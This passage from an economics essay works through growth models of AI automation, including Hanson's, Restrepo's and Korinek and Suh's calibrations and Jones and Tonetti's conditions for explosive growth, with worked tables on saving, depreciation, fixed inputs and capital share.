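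In the opposite case, machines would make all capital goods by themselves while consumer goods still needed workers. If consumer goods have a Cobb–Douglas production function, consumption grows at α times the growth rate of capital, so today's capital share matters a good deal. With capital growing at 15 percent a year, consumption would grow by 5 percent at α = 1/3 and by 6.3 percent at α = 0.42. Workers would keep a constant share of the income from consumer goods. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it relies on an elasticity of substitution of exactly one, but it shows that the outcome depends heavily on which industries machines can run alone.

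### Hanson's jump from 4.3 to 45 percent

The earliest of these calibrations, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), assumes a Cobb–Douglas economy with three inputs: labour, computers and all other capital, including education. Machines intelligent enough to replace people count as labour but cost the same as other computers. At first they are too expensive, so nobody builds them. Eventually a machine worker becomes as cheap as a human one, and from then on the supply of labour can grow as fast as investors want.

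His exponents were 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers. They add up to 0.77, so doubling all three inputs doesn't double output. Population grew by 1.5 percent a year, general technology by 1 percent, and computer prices halved every two years, which is a rate of about 35 percent a year. Before machine workers arrive, growth is:

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%

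Afterwards, machine labour joins computers, whose exponent becomes 0.27, and human population growth no longer matters:

(1% + 0.27 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

Growth rises about tenfold. A factor of two comes from the smaller denominator, because the economy can now produce labour. The remaining factor of five comes from applying the fall in computer prices to a quarter of the economy instead of a fiftieth. If computer prices never fell, the same formulas would give 2.9 percent growth before full automation and 4.3 percent after. If they fell 10 percent a year, growth would reach 16 percent.

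The 45 percent figure depends on machine workers getting cheaper as quickly as computer hardware did in the twentieth century. That may be plausible for office work, but robot motors and joints have never fallen in price that fast. Hanson called his parameters conservative. He did rule out any speed-up in research and assume strongly diminishing returns, but his price trend was not conservative.

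His results are also sensitive to the exponents. Raising all three by 20 percent, while lowering technology growth to keep the starting rate the same, cuts the later doubling time from 18 months to less than six. If jobs that only people can do keep an exponent of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months. In a variant where technology improves with experience, lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, no steady growth rate exists.

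Hanson's model has no constant q. He ignored depreciation and held the interest rate fixed instead of the saving rate, so investment rises by as much as the boom requires. This assumption is generous, and it doesn't explain who would do the saving.

### Growth at the speed of computing power

Another way to avoid choosing q is to take the growth of computing power as given. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can eventually do any kind of work with enough computation, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. It distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as arts and crafts, which doesn't. In the model, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work, but growth doesn't depend on it, so machines don't have to do every job for the economy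 to grow without relying on workers.

Output then becomes:

Y = A × (computing power + the computing power needed to replace the remaining workers)

with an extra term for supplementary work that only people do. The coefficient A, output per unit of computing power, corresponds to q. It affects how rich the economy is but not how fast it grows, because output grows at the same rate as computing power, and Restrepo doesn't derive that rate from saving.

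He does not forecast growth, but his historical figures allow a worked example. The world's computing capacity rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or 29 percent a year. If that pace continued after all the bottlenecks had gone, output would also grow by 29 percent a year. But somebody would have to pay for the hardware, and once investment is limited to a fraction of output, growth again depends on how much output a dollar's worth of computers can produce. The old trend is a poor guide to this because computers were then a tiny part of the economy, and savings from the rest of the economy could fund their expansion.

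Labour's share of income also goes to zero in the long run in Restrepo's model, because total wages stay limited while output keeps growing. Wages themselves do not go to zero. A worker earns at most what the computing power to replace them would cost, and total wages end up higher than before AI, provided that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources.

His estimates of the brain's computing speed also show how uncertain the price of a machine worker is. He puts the brain at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ calculations a second, which is 10 to 1,000 times the central figure in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. At that post's hardware prices, the computers to replace one person working around the clock would cost between about $140,000 and $14 million. With a gross return of 13.3 percent, renting them would cost between 7 percent of human wages and seven times human wages. These costs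 imply anything from rapid growth to no automation at all, though estimates of the brain are an indirect guide, and an AI system may need far less computation for a given job.

### Interpolating between 2 and 18 percent

Latham-Proença does not estimate q. He writes that he has no credible figure for an automated capital stock, which would include robots, data centres, power systems, factories and mines, plus the machinery to reproduce them all. He also doubts that today's saving and depreciation rates would still hold under full automation, so his calculator interpolates between 2 and 18 percent growth.

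He interpolates gross growth, g + δ, because this is the rate at which the economy produces new capital before losses from wear. With 5 percent depreciation the endpoints are 7 and 23 percent. If machines take over a fraction u of the work that people do now, then:

g + 5% = (7%)^(1−u) × (23%)^u

When machines do half of human work (u = 0.5), this gives gross growth of 12.7 percent, or the calculator's 7.7 percent after depreciation. At three quarters, growth after depreciation is 12.1 percent. Each further tenth of human work that machines take over multiplies gross growth by about 1.13, so the last tenth adds more than twice as many percentage points as the first.

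The task model supplies only part of this curve. Its equation for gross growth also depends on the amount of capital per worker and on how evenly tasks are split between people and machines, and both change during the transition. Latham-Proença replaces these effects with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which he calls an approximation. The lower endpoint also has a small problem, because he compares his 2 percent with American growth per person, while the capital equation needs growth in total output. Starting from the base case's 3 percent would give 8.6 percent at the halfway point and 12.7 percent at three quarters.

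The upper endpoint, 18 percent, matters more. It comes from a simulation by Korinek and Suh (2024), and Latham-Proença says it is neither an empirical estimate nor his precise forecast. He also says that full automation does not in general imply 18 percent growth. Less productive machines, weaker incentives to invest or a shortage of a fixed input could make growth much lower, while automated research could make it keep rising. The calculator estimates how much poorer countries lose by adopting AI late, and raising the endpoint from 10 to 30 percent more than triples its estimate.

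At the base case's 20 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation, 18 percent growth requires a q of 1.15. To reach that q in the robot-worker model with α = 1/3, robots would have to cost about 4 percent as much as workers if production is Cobb–Douglas, but only about 0.01 percent as much if σ is 0.5. Korinek and Suh reach 18 percent growth with a q of 0.5 because people in their model save far more than people do today. At the base case's rates, a q of 0.5 would give 5 percent growth.

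## Saving, depreciation and fixed inputs after full automation

The 18 percent growth rate that Latham-Proença borrowed depends largely on a high saving rate. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, assume machine productivity of 0.5 and depreciation of 10 percent a year, and let households choose how much to save, which comes to 56 percent of output. If households saved 20 percent, as in the base case, the same machines would produce no growth, because investment would only replace the tenth of the capital stock that wears out each year.

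### Saving as a choice

A fixed saving rate of one fifth means that people save the same share of their income whatever return their savings earn. This assumption causes little error while returns stay near their usual level. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, however, full automation raises the return on capital after depreciation from about 6 percent a year to 40 percent, and at least some people would probably change how much they save in response.

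If a household gives up one unit of consumption and invests it in machines, a year later it has 1 + q − δ units, because the machines have produced q and a fraction δ of them has worn out. The household values those later units less because it is impatient, and the rate at which it discounts the future is called time preference. It also expects to be richer, and extra consumption is worth less to richer people. If consumption grows by 1 percent, the value of one more unit falls by η percent, so a household with a high η is reluctant to shift consumption over time.

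A household that has planned well can't gain by saving a little more or a little less. The net return, q − δ, therefore has to equal time preference plus η times the growth rate, which gives:

g = (q − time preference − δ) / η

Korinek and Suh set the rate of time preference at 4 percent and η at 2, so growth is (50 − 4 − 10)/2, or 18 percent. Solving g = sq − δ for the saving rate s gives (0.18 + 0.10)/0.5, or 56 percent.

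This rule also lowers the productivity, q, that machines need to keep the economy growing without workers. If saving is fixed at 20 percent of output and depreciation is 5 percent, q has to exceed 0.25. If households choose how much to save, with the same depreciation, q only has to exceed time preference plus depreciation, which is 0.09. If q equaled today's marginal return of 0.133, the economy would then grow by 2.2 percent a year, but households would have to save 54 percent of output.

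### Four scenarios and their timing

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. The most demanding task that machines can do becomes exponentially harder over time, in line with past improvements in computer chips. Tasks are complements, with σ = 0.5, and the four scenarios differ in how many very demanding tasks there are:

| Scenario | What machines can do | Result |
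|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Another 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Output grows about 2% a year and wages keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse; growth settles at 18% |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years; growth takes off sooner |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks soon, but never all of them | Wages collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

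Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can perform every task people can. The dates are assumptions taken from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away.

Growth takes off before machines can do every task. Workers are scarce only while there is more capital for each automated task than labour for each remaining one. The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital per worker, so workers stop being scarce once machines can do 82 percent of tasks (4.6/5.6). Machines can do 61 percent at the start. If they took over the rest at an even pace over five years, they would pass 82 percent after 2.7 years, which fits the wage collapse in the aggressive scenario. From then on a worker earns the same as a unit of capital, 0.5, compared with about 1.4 at the start. Trammell and Korinek show that a model can fit today's data equally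 well and imply a different wage after automation, so the simulations don't establish how far real wages would fall.

In Korinek and Suh's calibration, about 15 percentage points of the 18 percent growth rate come from the rise in saving. Their economy initially produces 0.46 units of output per unit of capital, so a q of 0.5 is only slightly higher. If capital initially grows by 2 percent a year, as output does, investment is 26 percent of output. Had households kept saving 26 percent, full automation would have raised growth only to about 3 percent.

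Households save more after full automation because the return on an additional unit of capital rises from 16 percent to 50 percent before depreciation. They also can no longer rely on rising wages. While production requires workers, automation raises wages even for people who save nothing. After full automation, with technology constant, consumption can grow only if the capital stock grows.

Saving 56 percent of output would at first force households to cut their consumption by more than a fifth, even though output from the starting capital stock jumps by 31 percent when workers stop being scarce. Consumption would then grow by 18 percent a year and pass its old level within two years, so the sacrifice makes sense for a household that trusts the forecast. But the model has a single representative household that owns all the capital. In reality, many people own almost none, and they would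 face this choice just after losing most of their wages.

### How much people might save

The rule for chosen saving passes a simple test on today's economy. In the base case capital earns 8.3 percent after depreciation, and with time preference of 4 percent and η = 2 the rule predicts growth of 2.2 percent per person, close to the actual 2 percent. The trouble is that many other pairs of numbers pass the same test. In this worked example each row reproduces today's 2 percent exactly, and the last two columns apply the same preferences to Korinek and Suh's machines:

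| η | Time preference that fits today | Growth after full automation | Saving rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 34% | 87% |
| 2 | 4.3% | 18% | 56% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 13% | 45% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 10% | 40% |

We can't distinguish these rows using today's returns and growth, because the rows differ only in how people would respond to returns that nobody has seen across a whole economy.

National saving rates make the top row hard to believe. In China, the best-known case of very high saving, gross saving peaked at about half of GDP around 2010. A rate of 56 percent would be slightly higher than that, and 87 percent is far above any rate a large economy has reached. China's saving also included large amounts by companies and the state, so it is weak evidence of what households would choose on their own.

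Evidence on how saving responds to returns is also thin. In their scenarios for 2030, Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1 percent rise in the gross return increases the capital stock by 3 percent. They adapted this from Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), whose figure is about twice as high but describes a response that takes decades. Moll and colleagues also note that much of the evidence suggests a weaker response.

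Even the halved figure requires very fast investment. In the most extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI. Capital in that model is normally worth about 3.5 years of output, so the extra capital is worth almost two years of output. To build it in four years, the economy would have to invest roughly half its output every year on top of its normal investment. The middle scenario requires extra investment of about 12 percent of output a year. Korinek and colleagues allow some of the money to come from abroad, but half of American output would be a very large amount to borrow each year. With an elasticity of 1 instead of 3, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario falls from 32 to 21 percent.

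According to Trammell and Korinek, American spending on information-processing equipment of all kinds was less than 2 percent of GDP in 2024. Raising the saving rate from 20 to 56 percent would require additional investment of about twenty times that amount.

Saving could also rise without anyone changing their habits, because full automation moves income from workers to owners. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly off capital save more of their income than people who live off wages. If workers save 5 percent of their wages and owners save 20 percent of their income after depreciation, the gross saving rate in the base case is the usual 20 percent. If owners received all income and q were 0.4, the gross saving rate would rise to 30 percent and growth would be 7 percent a year instead of 3. If workers save nothing today, owners must save 36 percent of their income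 after depreciation to produce the same 20 percent rate, and growth after full automation would be 12.6 percent a year.

Automation could also reduce saving. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Sachs and Kotlikoff in which young people save half their wages, while old people live off their investments and spend everything. Better robots lower wages, so the young have less to invest. If robots become 21 percent more productive, wages and investment both fall by 9 percent, and output eventually falls too. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this describes the present, given the evidence on who saves. The model is still a useful warning, because much of today's capital belongs to retired people who are spending it.

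Higher returns can make people save less, since a person with a savings target reaches it sooner. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, doubling q from 0.5 to 1 lowers the saving rate from 56 to 53 percent, although growth rises to 43 percent. Trammell and Korinek show that if technology keeps raising q, saving can't fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating unless η rises without limit as people get richer.

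### Buildings, machines and chips

The base case's 5 percent depreciation rate is an average over a capital stock that is mostly buildings. American statisticians use rates of roughly 2 to 3 percent a year for offices and factories and 10 to 12 percent for industrial machinery. If buildings make up three quarters of the stock's value and depreciate at 3 percent, and machinery makes up the rest and depreciates at 11 percent, the whole stock depreciates at 5 percent a year.

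Computing equipment loses its value much faster. Large cloud companies have mostly written off their servers over five or six years, or 17 to 20 percent a year. Some investors argue that AI chips are worth little after three years, which would mean 33 percent a year. Nobody yet has a long record of how the newest chips age under constant use.

An automated economy would need far more of this equipment. If its capital were 40 percent buildings, 35 percent machinery and robots, and 25 percent computers, and computers lost 20 percent of their value a year, the average depreciation rate would be 10 percent. Korinek and Suh use this rate. Korinek and colleagues use 5 percent in their scenarios for 2030, in which people still do most of the work.

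With a fixed saving rate, raising depreciation from 5 to 10 percent lowers growth by five percentage points. The drop is smaller when households choose their saving rate, because they save more to replace the equipment that wears out. With η = 2 and q = 0.5, they raise their saving rate from 51 to 56 percent, and growth falls from 20.5 to 18 percent.

A high depreciation rate for chips can exaggerate the damage, though. Chips lose value largely because better ones arrive. An old chip that still works does as many calculations as before, and its eventual replacement will do many more for the same money. A forecaster who includes this loss of value in δ should also let q rise over time. Otherwise the model omits the gains from better chips.

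Fast growth also lowers the share of chips that retire each year, because more of the stock is new. If every chip lasts exactly five years, a fifth of a constant stock retires each year, compared with only about 12 percent of a stock that grows by 18 percent a year.

The next table applies g = sq − δ to a range of values:

| q | s = 20%, δ = 5% | s = 20%, δ = 10% | s = 30%, δ = 5% | s = 30%, δ = 10% | s = 50%, δ = 5% | s = 50%, δ = 10% |
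|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.133 | −2.3% | −7.3% | −1.0% | −6.0% | 1.7% | −3.3% |
| 0.4 | 3% | −2% | 7% | 2% | 15% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0% | 10% | 5% | 20% | 15% |
| 0.75 | 10% | 5% | 17.5% | 12.5% | 32.5% | 27.5% |
| 1 | 15% | 10% | 25% | 20% | 45% | 40% |

As before, a negative number means only that capital can't sustain growth by itself. A higher saving rate raises growth more when machines are more productive. Raising it from 20 to 50 percent adds 12 percentage points to growth when q is 0.4 and 30 points when q is 1.

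Latham-Proença points out that 25 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation would also give 18 percent growth if q were 0.92, nearly twice Korinek and Suh's value. Two growth forecasts can therefore match even if they are based on very different values of q.

### Land and other inputs that can't be multiplied

The rule g = sq − δ assumes that an economy can make more of everything it needs. Korinek and Suh list land, space, minerals and sunlight as exceptions. They expect chips and chip factories to be bottlenecks in the short term, but people and machines can build more of those. *The Economics of Transformative AI* makes the same distinction and suggests that energy, food and housing may become more expensive relative to computers and robots.

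Suppose fixed inputs receive a share φ of income, and the elasticity of substitution between them and everything else is one. After full automation, output is:

Y = A · K^(1−φ) · (fixed inputs)^φ

This is the Solow model again, with land in the place of workers. Returns to capital diminish, but only slightly. The long-run formula from partial automation, TFP growth/(1 − α), therefore applies with α equal to 1 − φ:

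long-run growth = TFP growth / φ

With the base case's TFP growth of 1.33 percent, long-run growth is 26.7 percent a year if φ, the income share of land and resources, is 5 percent and 13.3 percent if φ is 10 percent. Raising φ by five percentage points therefore halves long-run growth, though the same change would hardly matter in a model of today's economy.

Without fixed inputs, steady TFP growth makes the growth rate of output rise without limit. Fixed inputs limit that rate, and the saving rate no longer affects it in the long run. If some inputs are fixed and TFP doesn't grow, output eventually stops growing.

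These limits are very distant, however. The approach follows the same logistic curve as under partial automation, and output per unit of capital closes the gap at a rate of TFP growth plus φ times depreciation, which is only 1.6 percent a year when φ is 5 percent. This worked example starts with a q of 0.4, 20 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation:

| Share of fixed inputs | Growth at first | After 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | Long run |
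|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 6.8% | 11.9% | 26.7% | no limit |
| 5% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 9.4% | 15.3% | 26.7% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 7.7% | 10.5% | 13.3% |

Fixed inputs reduce growth by at most about one percentage point in the first twenty years. Closing half the gap in output per unit of capital takes about 100 years if their share is 5 percent and 65 years if it is 10 percent. The formula TFP growth/φ is therefore nearly useless as a forecast for this century, although it correctly shows that growth can't accelerate forever.

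In an economy that starts with very productive machines, growth falls toward its long-run rate just as slowly. With a q of 1, a 5 percent share for fixed inputs and no technical progress, the long-run rate is zero, but growth starts at about 14 percent and is still 12 percent after twenty years and 9 percent after fifty. Output after fifty years would be about 300 times its starting level, with the same amount of land.

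Korinek and Suh add the fixed input to their business-as-usual scenario, where some tasks always need people. They give it a 10 percent share and hold TFP constant. Wages now peak after about 10 years, and workers stop being scarce after 25, because the fixed input slows capital accumulation while automation continues at the same pace. Households keep adding capital until its gross return falls to the sum of time preference and depreciation, which is 14 percent, and then growth stops.

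That end point can be extremely far away. When fixed inputs have a 10 percent share, a tenfold increase in capital lowers the return by only about a fifth. If q is 0.5, the return starts at 45 percent (90 percent of q), and the capital stock has to grow more than 100,000-fold before the return falls to 14 percent.

### When nothing can replace the fixed input

All of this depends on an elasticity of one, which lets an economy produce any amount from a fixed area of land if it has enough machines. If σ is below one, fixed inputs limit the level of output and not just its growth rate. With unlimited capital and constant technology, output can rise at most by a factor of:

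(1/φ)^(σ/(1−σ))

This is the formula for unlimited productivity in some tasks, with φ as the share of GDP that stays scarce. At σ = 0.5, output can grow twentyfold if the share is 5 percent and tenfold if it is 10 percent. At σ = 0.3, the factors are only 3.6 and 2.7. At σ = 0.8, output could grow 160,000-fold with a 5 percent share, so a σ only modestly below one hardly limits growth in practice.

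This limit also slows growth much sooner. In the same example as before, with a q of 1, an initial 5 percent share and no technical progress, but with σ at 0.5, growth again starts at about 14 percent. After 14 years output has risen fivefold, the owners of land and resources receive 25 percent of income, and growth has fallen to 8 percent. After 28 years output has risen tenfold, their share is 50 percent, and growth is below 3 percent. Trammell and Korinek explain that the income share of fixed inputs approaches 100 percent if capital keeps growing relative to them, but in this example depreciation stops the growth of capital first.

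Technical progress that improves all inputs equally raises the ceiling on output only at the rate of that progress, so long-run growth is 1.33 percent a year rather than 26.7 percent. The most important factor would be how quickly the economy reduces the land, energy and material needed for each unit of output.

Trammell and Korinek think such a hard limit is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future, and use an elasticity of one. They note that less than 5 percent of income goes to natural resources, with no noticeable rise in that share, and that rare-earth metals are common in the Earth's crust at low concentrations. People also use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight delivers to the planet over the same period.

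Land's stable share is weaker evidence than it looks, because two opposing effects could have offset each other for a century. If land and capital are complements, growing capital should push up land's share, while better farming, mining and engineering push it down. Automation and better machines may have kept the capital share steady in the same way. If capital suddenly started growing faster, the two effects on land's share might no longer offset each other.

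At these growth rates, the energy figure is reassuring for the next few decades but not much longer. If energy use grew in line with output at 15 percent a year, it would increase 5,000-fold in about 60 years, or in about 50 years at 18 percent.

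## Automated research: when small changes in calibration make growth explosive

In the earlier sections, technology improves at a fixed pace, if at all. Once machines can also do research, that pace depends on automation. More output funds more research, which produces better machines. These take over more tasks in both factories and laboratories, which raises output again. Growth settles at a steady rate if each round adds less than the one before, but if each round adds more, growth explodes in the theoretical sense, meaning that output becomes infinite at a finite date. Real output can't be infinite, so the equations must stop describing the economy by that date.

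### Explosion without complete automation

Aghion and colleagues found that growth can explode even if people still do some of the work. Their example is a Cobb–Douglas economy with a constant population, where output is A · K^α · L^(1−α) as before and research adds to A:

new ideas per year = constant × K^b · A^ϕ

Here b is the fraction of research tasks that machines do, and the constant reflects a fixed number of scientists. Past discoveries make new ones easier if the exponent ϕ is positive and harder if it is negative.

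Suppose A rises by 1 percent. Once capital has adjusted, output and capital are both higher by 1/(1 − α) percent, which is the multiplier from partial automation. The extra capital raises research by b/(1 − α) percent. Because ϕ changes the difficulty of research as A grows, A ends up higher by that amount divided by 1 − ϕ. Growth explodes if this second gain in A is larger than the first:

b / ((1 − α)(1 − ϕ)) > 1

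(Aghion and colleagues also allow A to have an exponent other than one in the production function, which would multiply the left-hand side.)

The capital share enters through 1 − α, so a higher share means that machines need to do less of the research. This worked example gives the fraction of research tasks that machines must exceed for growth to explode:

| ϕ | α = 1/3 | α = 0.42 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
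| 0.5 | 33% | 29% | 13% |
| 0 | 67% | 58% | 25% |
| −1 | impossible | impossible | 50% |
| −2 | impossible | impossible | 75% |

Raising α from one third to 0.42 lowers the threshold somewhat, but ϕ matters far more. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that research has become much less productive over time, which suggests a strongly negative ϕ for the economy as a whole. With ϕ at −2, even fully automated research would not make growth explode unless α exceeded two thirds.

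The condition also requires an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of one. When σ is below one, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit growth. Growth can then explode only if machines take over every task or the fraction left to people keeps shrinking towards zero.

### Adding research to the task model

Jones and Tonetti put this loop into a model with complementary tasks and set σ at 0.3. The economy spends a fixed fraction of its output on research, which adds to a stock of ideas, Q:

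growth rate of ideas = constant × R^λ / Q^(1−ϕ)

R is research spending. The exponent λ describes how quickly extra spending runs into diminishing returns within a year. Jones and Tonetti set it at 1, which means there are no such diminishing returns. They take ϕ = −2 from the research on declining productivity. With these values, if the stock of ideas doubles, research spending has to rise eightfold to keep ideas growing at the same rate.

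A 1 percent increase in ideas makes machines θk percent better at the tasks they can do and people θℓ percent better at theirs. Jones and Tonetti set θℓ at 0.5, which they acknowledge comes from introspection. They ask how much better a graduate today would be than one in 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer. They assume ideas initially grow by 1 percent a year, so θk is roughly the percentage by which machines improve each year. They set θk at 4.13 to match the past rate of machine improvement in private business as a whole, and at 9.96 to match the rate in the computer industry.

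Firms automate a task as soon as machines can do it more cheaply, so the pace of automation depends on how fast machines improve and how hard the remaining tasks are. Research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so machines take over both at the same pace. The saving rate, depreciation rate, population growth and initial capital-output ratio are the same as in the base case.

The weakest part of the calibration is the measure of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each industry, all of which people could in principle do, and then judge how far machines had taken over each one in different years. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, so they took over an average of 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

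The rest of the accounting depends on that rate. With σ at 0.3, automation of 1.7 percent a year should have made labour about 2.4 percent more productive each year, because the same workers concentrated on fewer tasks. Labour's measured productivity in the model rose by only 2.3 percent. That leaves about −0.1 percent for everything except better machines, so better machines have to explain the rest of TFP growth. With a capital share of 0.35, this implies that machines improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If ChatGPT's automation rate is twice the true one, that gap falls to 0.1 points. Jones and Tonetti reasonably call the measurement "heroic".

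### Two speeds of machine improvement

If machines improve as they do in private business, growth in income per person starts at 2 percent and reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant.

Jones and Tonetti simulate this future under each of their three assumptions about the hardest tasks. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. If machines can eventually do every task, growth explodes. In the baseline, which lies between these two cases, the fraction of tasks done by people approaches zero but never reaches it. The three paths are nearly identical for about 75 years, so economists in such an economy could not tell from the next few decades of data which path it was on.

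If machines improve at the pace of the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent around 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulation starts in 2020, so it assumes that machines of every kind, including tractors and hospital equipment, began to improve at the pace of computers that year. The result is better read as an explosion about 40 years after such a break than as a forecast for 2060.

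These numbers have moved between drafts. The next table compares the January and March 2026 drafts with the slides that Jones presented in May:

| Result | January | March | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business: income gain over constant growth by 2040 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Private business: income gain by 2060 | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Computers: growth in 2030 | – | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Computers: growth in 2040 | – | 9.6% | 13.0% |
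| Computers: income in 2050, relative to constant growth | – | 7.4 times | 23.5 times |

The private business results barely changed after March, while income in the computer case roughly tripled. We'd expect such a large change in a model with a strong feedback loop, where a small change in any number compounds for thirty years.

The historical estimates changed too. In January Jones and Tonetti reported that machines had improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people and other sources of productivity combined, and that freezing automation in 1950 would have eliminated essentially all later TFP growth. In March they lowered the minimum gap to 3 points and the lost TFP growth to 87 percent. They warn in both drafts that the numbers may change. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's contribution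 to past growth at around half.

### The long-run capital share and the edge of an explosion

Whether growth explodes in the baseline version depends on one number, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. It measures how much of a gain in ideas carries over to the next round of the loop.

Suppose the stock of ideas rises by 1 percent. Machines become θk percent better, which raises output in proportion to capital's share of costs, α. People become θℓ percent better, which raises output in proportion to labour's share, 1 − α. Once capital has grown in line with output, output per person is higher by θℓ + θk · α/(1 − α) percent. Research spending rises by the same percentage, and the stock of ideas eventually rises by λ/(1 − ϕ), or one third, of that:

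Φ = (λ / (1 − ϕ)) × (θℓ + θk · α/(1 − α))

In the private business case, α settles at about 0.36 and Φ is 0.95. One percent more ideas leads to another 0.95 percent, then another 0.90, and so on, for a total of 20 times the original gain. In the computer case, Φ is 2.06, so each round of gains is about twice as large as the last.

If Φ is below one, growth settles at a steady rate that depends on population growth, because more people produce more output and so pay for more research:

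long-run growth per person = population growth × Φ / (1 − Φ)

With Φ at 0.95, growth is 19 percent a year if the population grows by 1 percent, and just under 6 percent if it grows by 0.3 percent, the rate the Congressional Budget Office projects for the United States.

As Φ gets close to one, the denominator approaches zero, and tiny changes in α have enormous effects. The next table is a worked example that changes only the long-run capital share and keeps the other private business values:

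| Long-run capital share | Φ | Long-run growth per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.76 | 3% |
| 1/3 | 0.86 | 6% |
| 0.35 | 0.91 | 10% |
| 0.36 | 0.94 | 16% |
| 0.37 | 0.98 | 39% |
| 0.38 | 1.01 | explosive |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | explosive |

The conventional capital share of one third produces fast but steady growth, while the measured share of 0.42 produces explosive growth. The boundary is 0.377, well within the range of reasonable estimates for the American capital share.

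The March draft gives two values for the long-run share, one on each side of that boundary. In the model this share equals 1/(μ(1 − σ)), where μ describes how quickly tasks become harder for machines. The text gives a share of 0.36, but the parameter table lists μ as 3.46, which implies a share of 0.41 and a Φ of 1.13, so growth would explode even in the private business case. The same line of the table lists a companion parameter, μ₀, as 3.93. Swapping μ and μ₀ gives a share of 0.36 and reproduces both published values of Φ, 0.95 and 2.06. The table therefore almost certainly lists them in the wrong order, and 0.36 is the share that Jones and Tonetti used.

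The table above overstates how much the capital share matters, because it changes α but holds the other numbers fixed, and the estimate of how fast machines improve also depends on α. In Jones and Tonetti's data, output per worker grew by about 2.3 percent a year and capital per worker by a little over 3 percent. If α were 0.42 instead of 0.35 throughout that period, capital accumulation would explain more of the growth, and TFP growth would have been about 1.0 percent a year instead of 1.2. Dividing what is left by the larger share gives a machine advantage of about 2.6 percentage points a year, down from 3.6. Φ is then about 0.9, and the same calculation with α at one third also gives about 0.9. As with the multiplier under partial automation, the starting share nearly cancels out if the model has to fit the same history.

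Crossing the boundary also makes little difference for a very long time. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula for the time until output becomes infinite:

years ≈ 1 / ((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate)

For the computer case this is 1/(1.06 × 0.042), or 23 years. In the full simulation it is about 40 years because weak links slow growth. For an economy with a Φ of 1.16 and initial growth of 2 percent, the formula gives about 300 years. Two economies with Φ slightly above and slightly below one would grow at nearly the same rate for the rest of this century, even though growth eventually explodes in the one with the higher Φ.

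### Why a slower start can mean a bigger explosion

Jones and Tonetti also connect Φ to quantities that are easier to observe:

Φ ≈ (yearly improvement in people + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of total output

For private business this is (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, which is 0.98. For computers, with an automation rate of 4 percent, it is 2.1. The capital share doesn't appear, for the reason just given. The denominator is the growth rate of total output, because total output pays for research.

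A lower starting growth rate raises Φ. This worked example varies it, with the automation rate that ChatGPT's answers imply and with half that rate:

| Starting growth of total output | Φ, automation rate 1.7% | Φ, automation rate 0.85% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| 2.5% | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| 2.1% | 1.39 | 0.82 |
| 1.8% | 1.63 | 0.95 |

The last two growth rates are the Congressional Budget Office's projections for the late 2020s and early 2030s. Φ is well above one when either is combined with the original automation rate.

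Counterintuitively, a sluggish economy is more likely to explode, because the automation rate stays the same. Research spending grows in line with output, so if machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year while research spending grew by only 1.8 percent, research must be more productive than we thought, which makes the loop stronger. In the model, the same growth rate of ideas with slower growth in research spending implies a less negative ϕ, about −0.8 instead of −2.

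That makes the calculation a poor argument for expecting an explosion in the 2030s. The 1.7 percent is an average since 1950, a period when the economy mostly grew faster than it does now, so it shouldn't be paired with a growth forecast for the next decade. In Jones and Tonetti's data, automation seems to have slowed slightly since 2000. If automation, people's improvement and output all slow in the same proportion, Φ doesn't change. The table does show that a forecaster can't update the starting growth rate in this model without revisiting the rest of the calibration, because a change of one percentage point is enough to turn steady growth into explosive growth.

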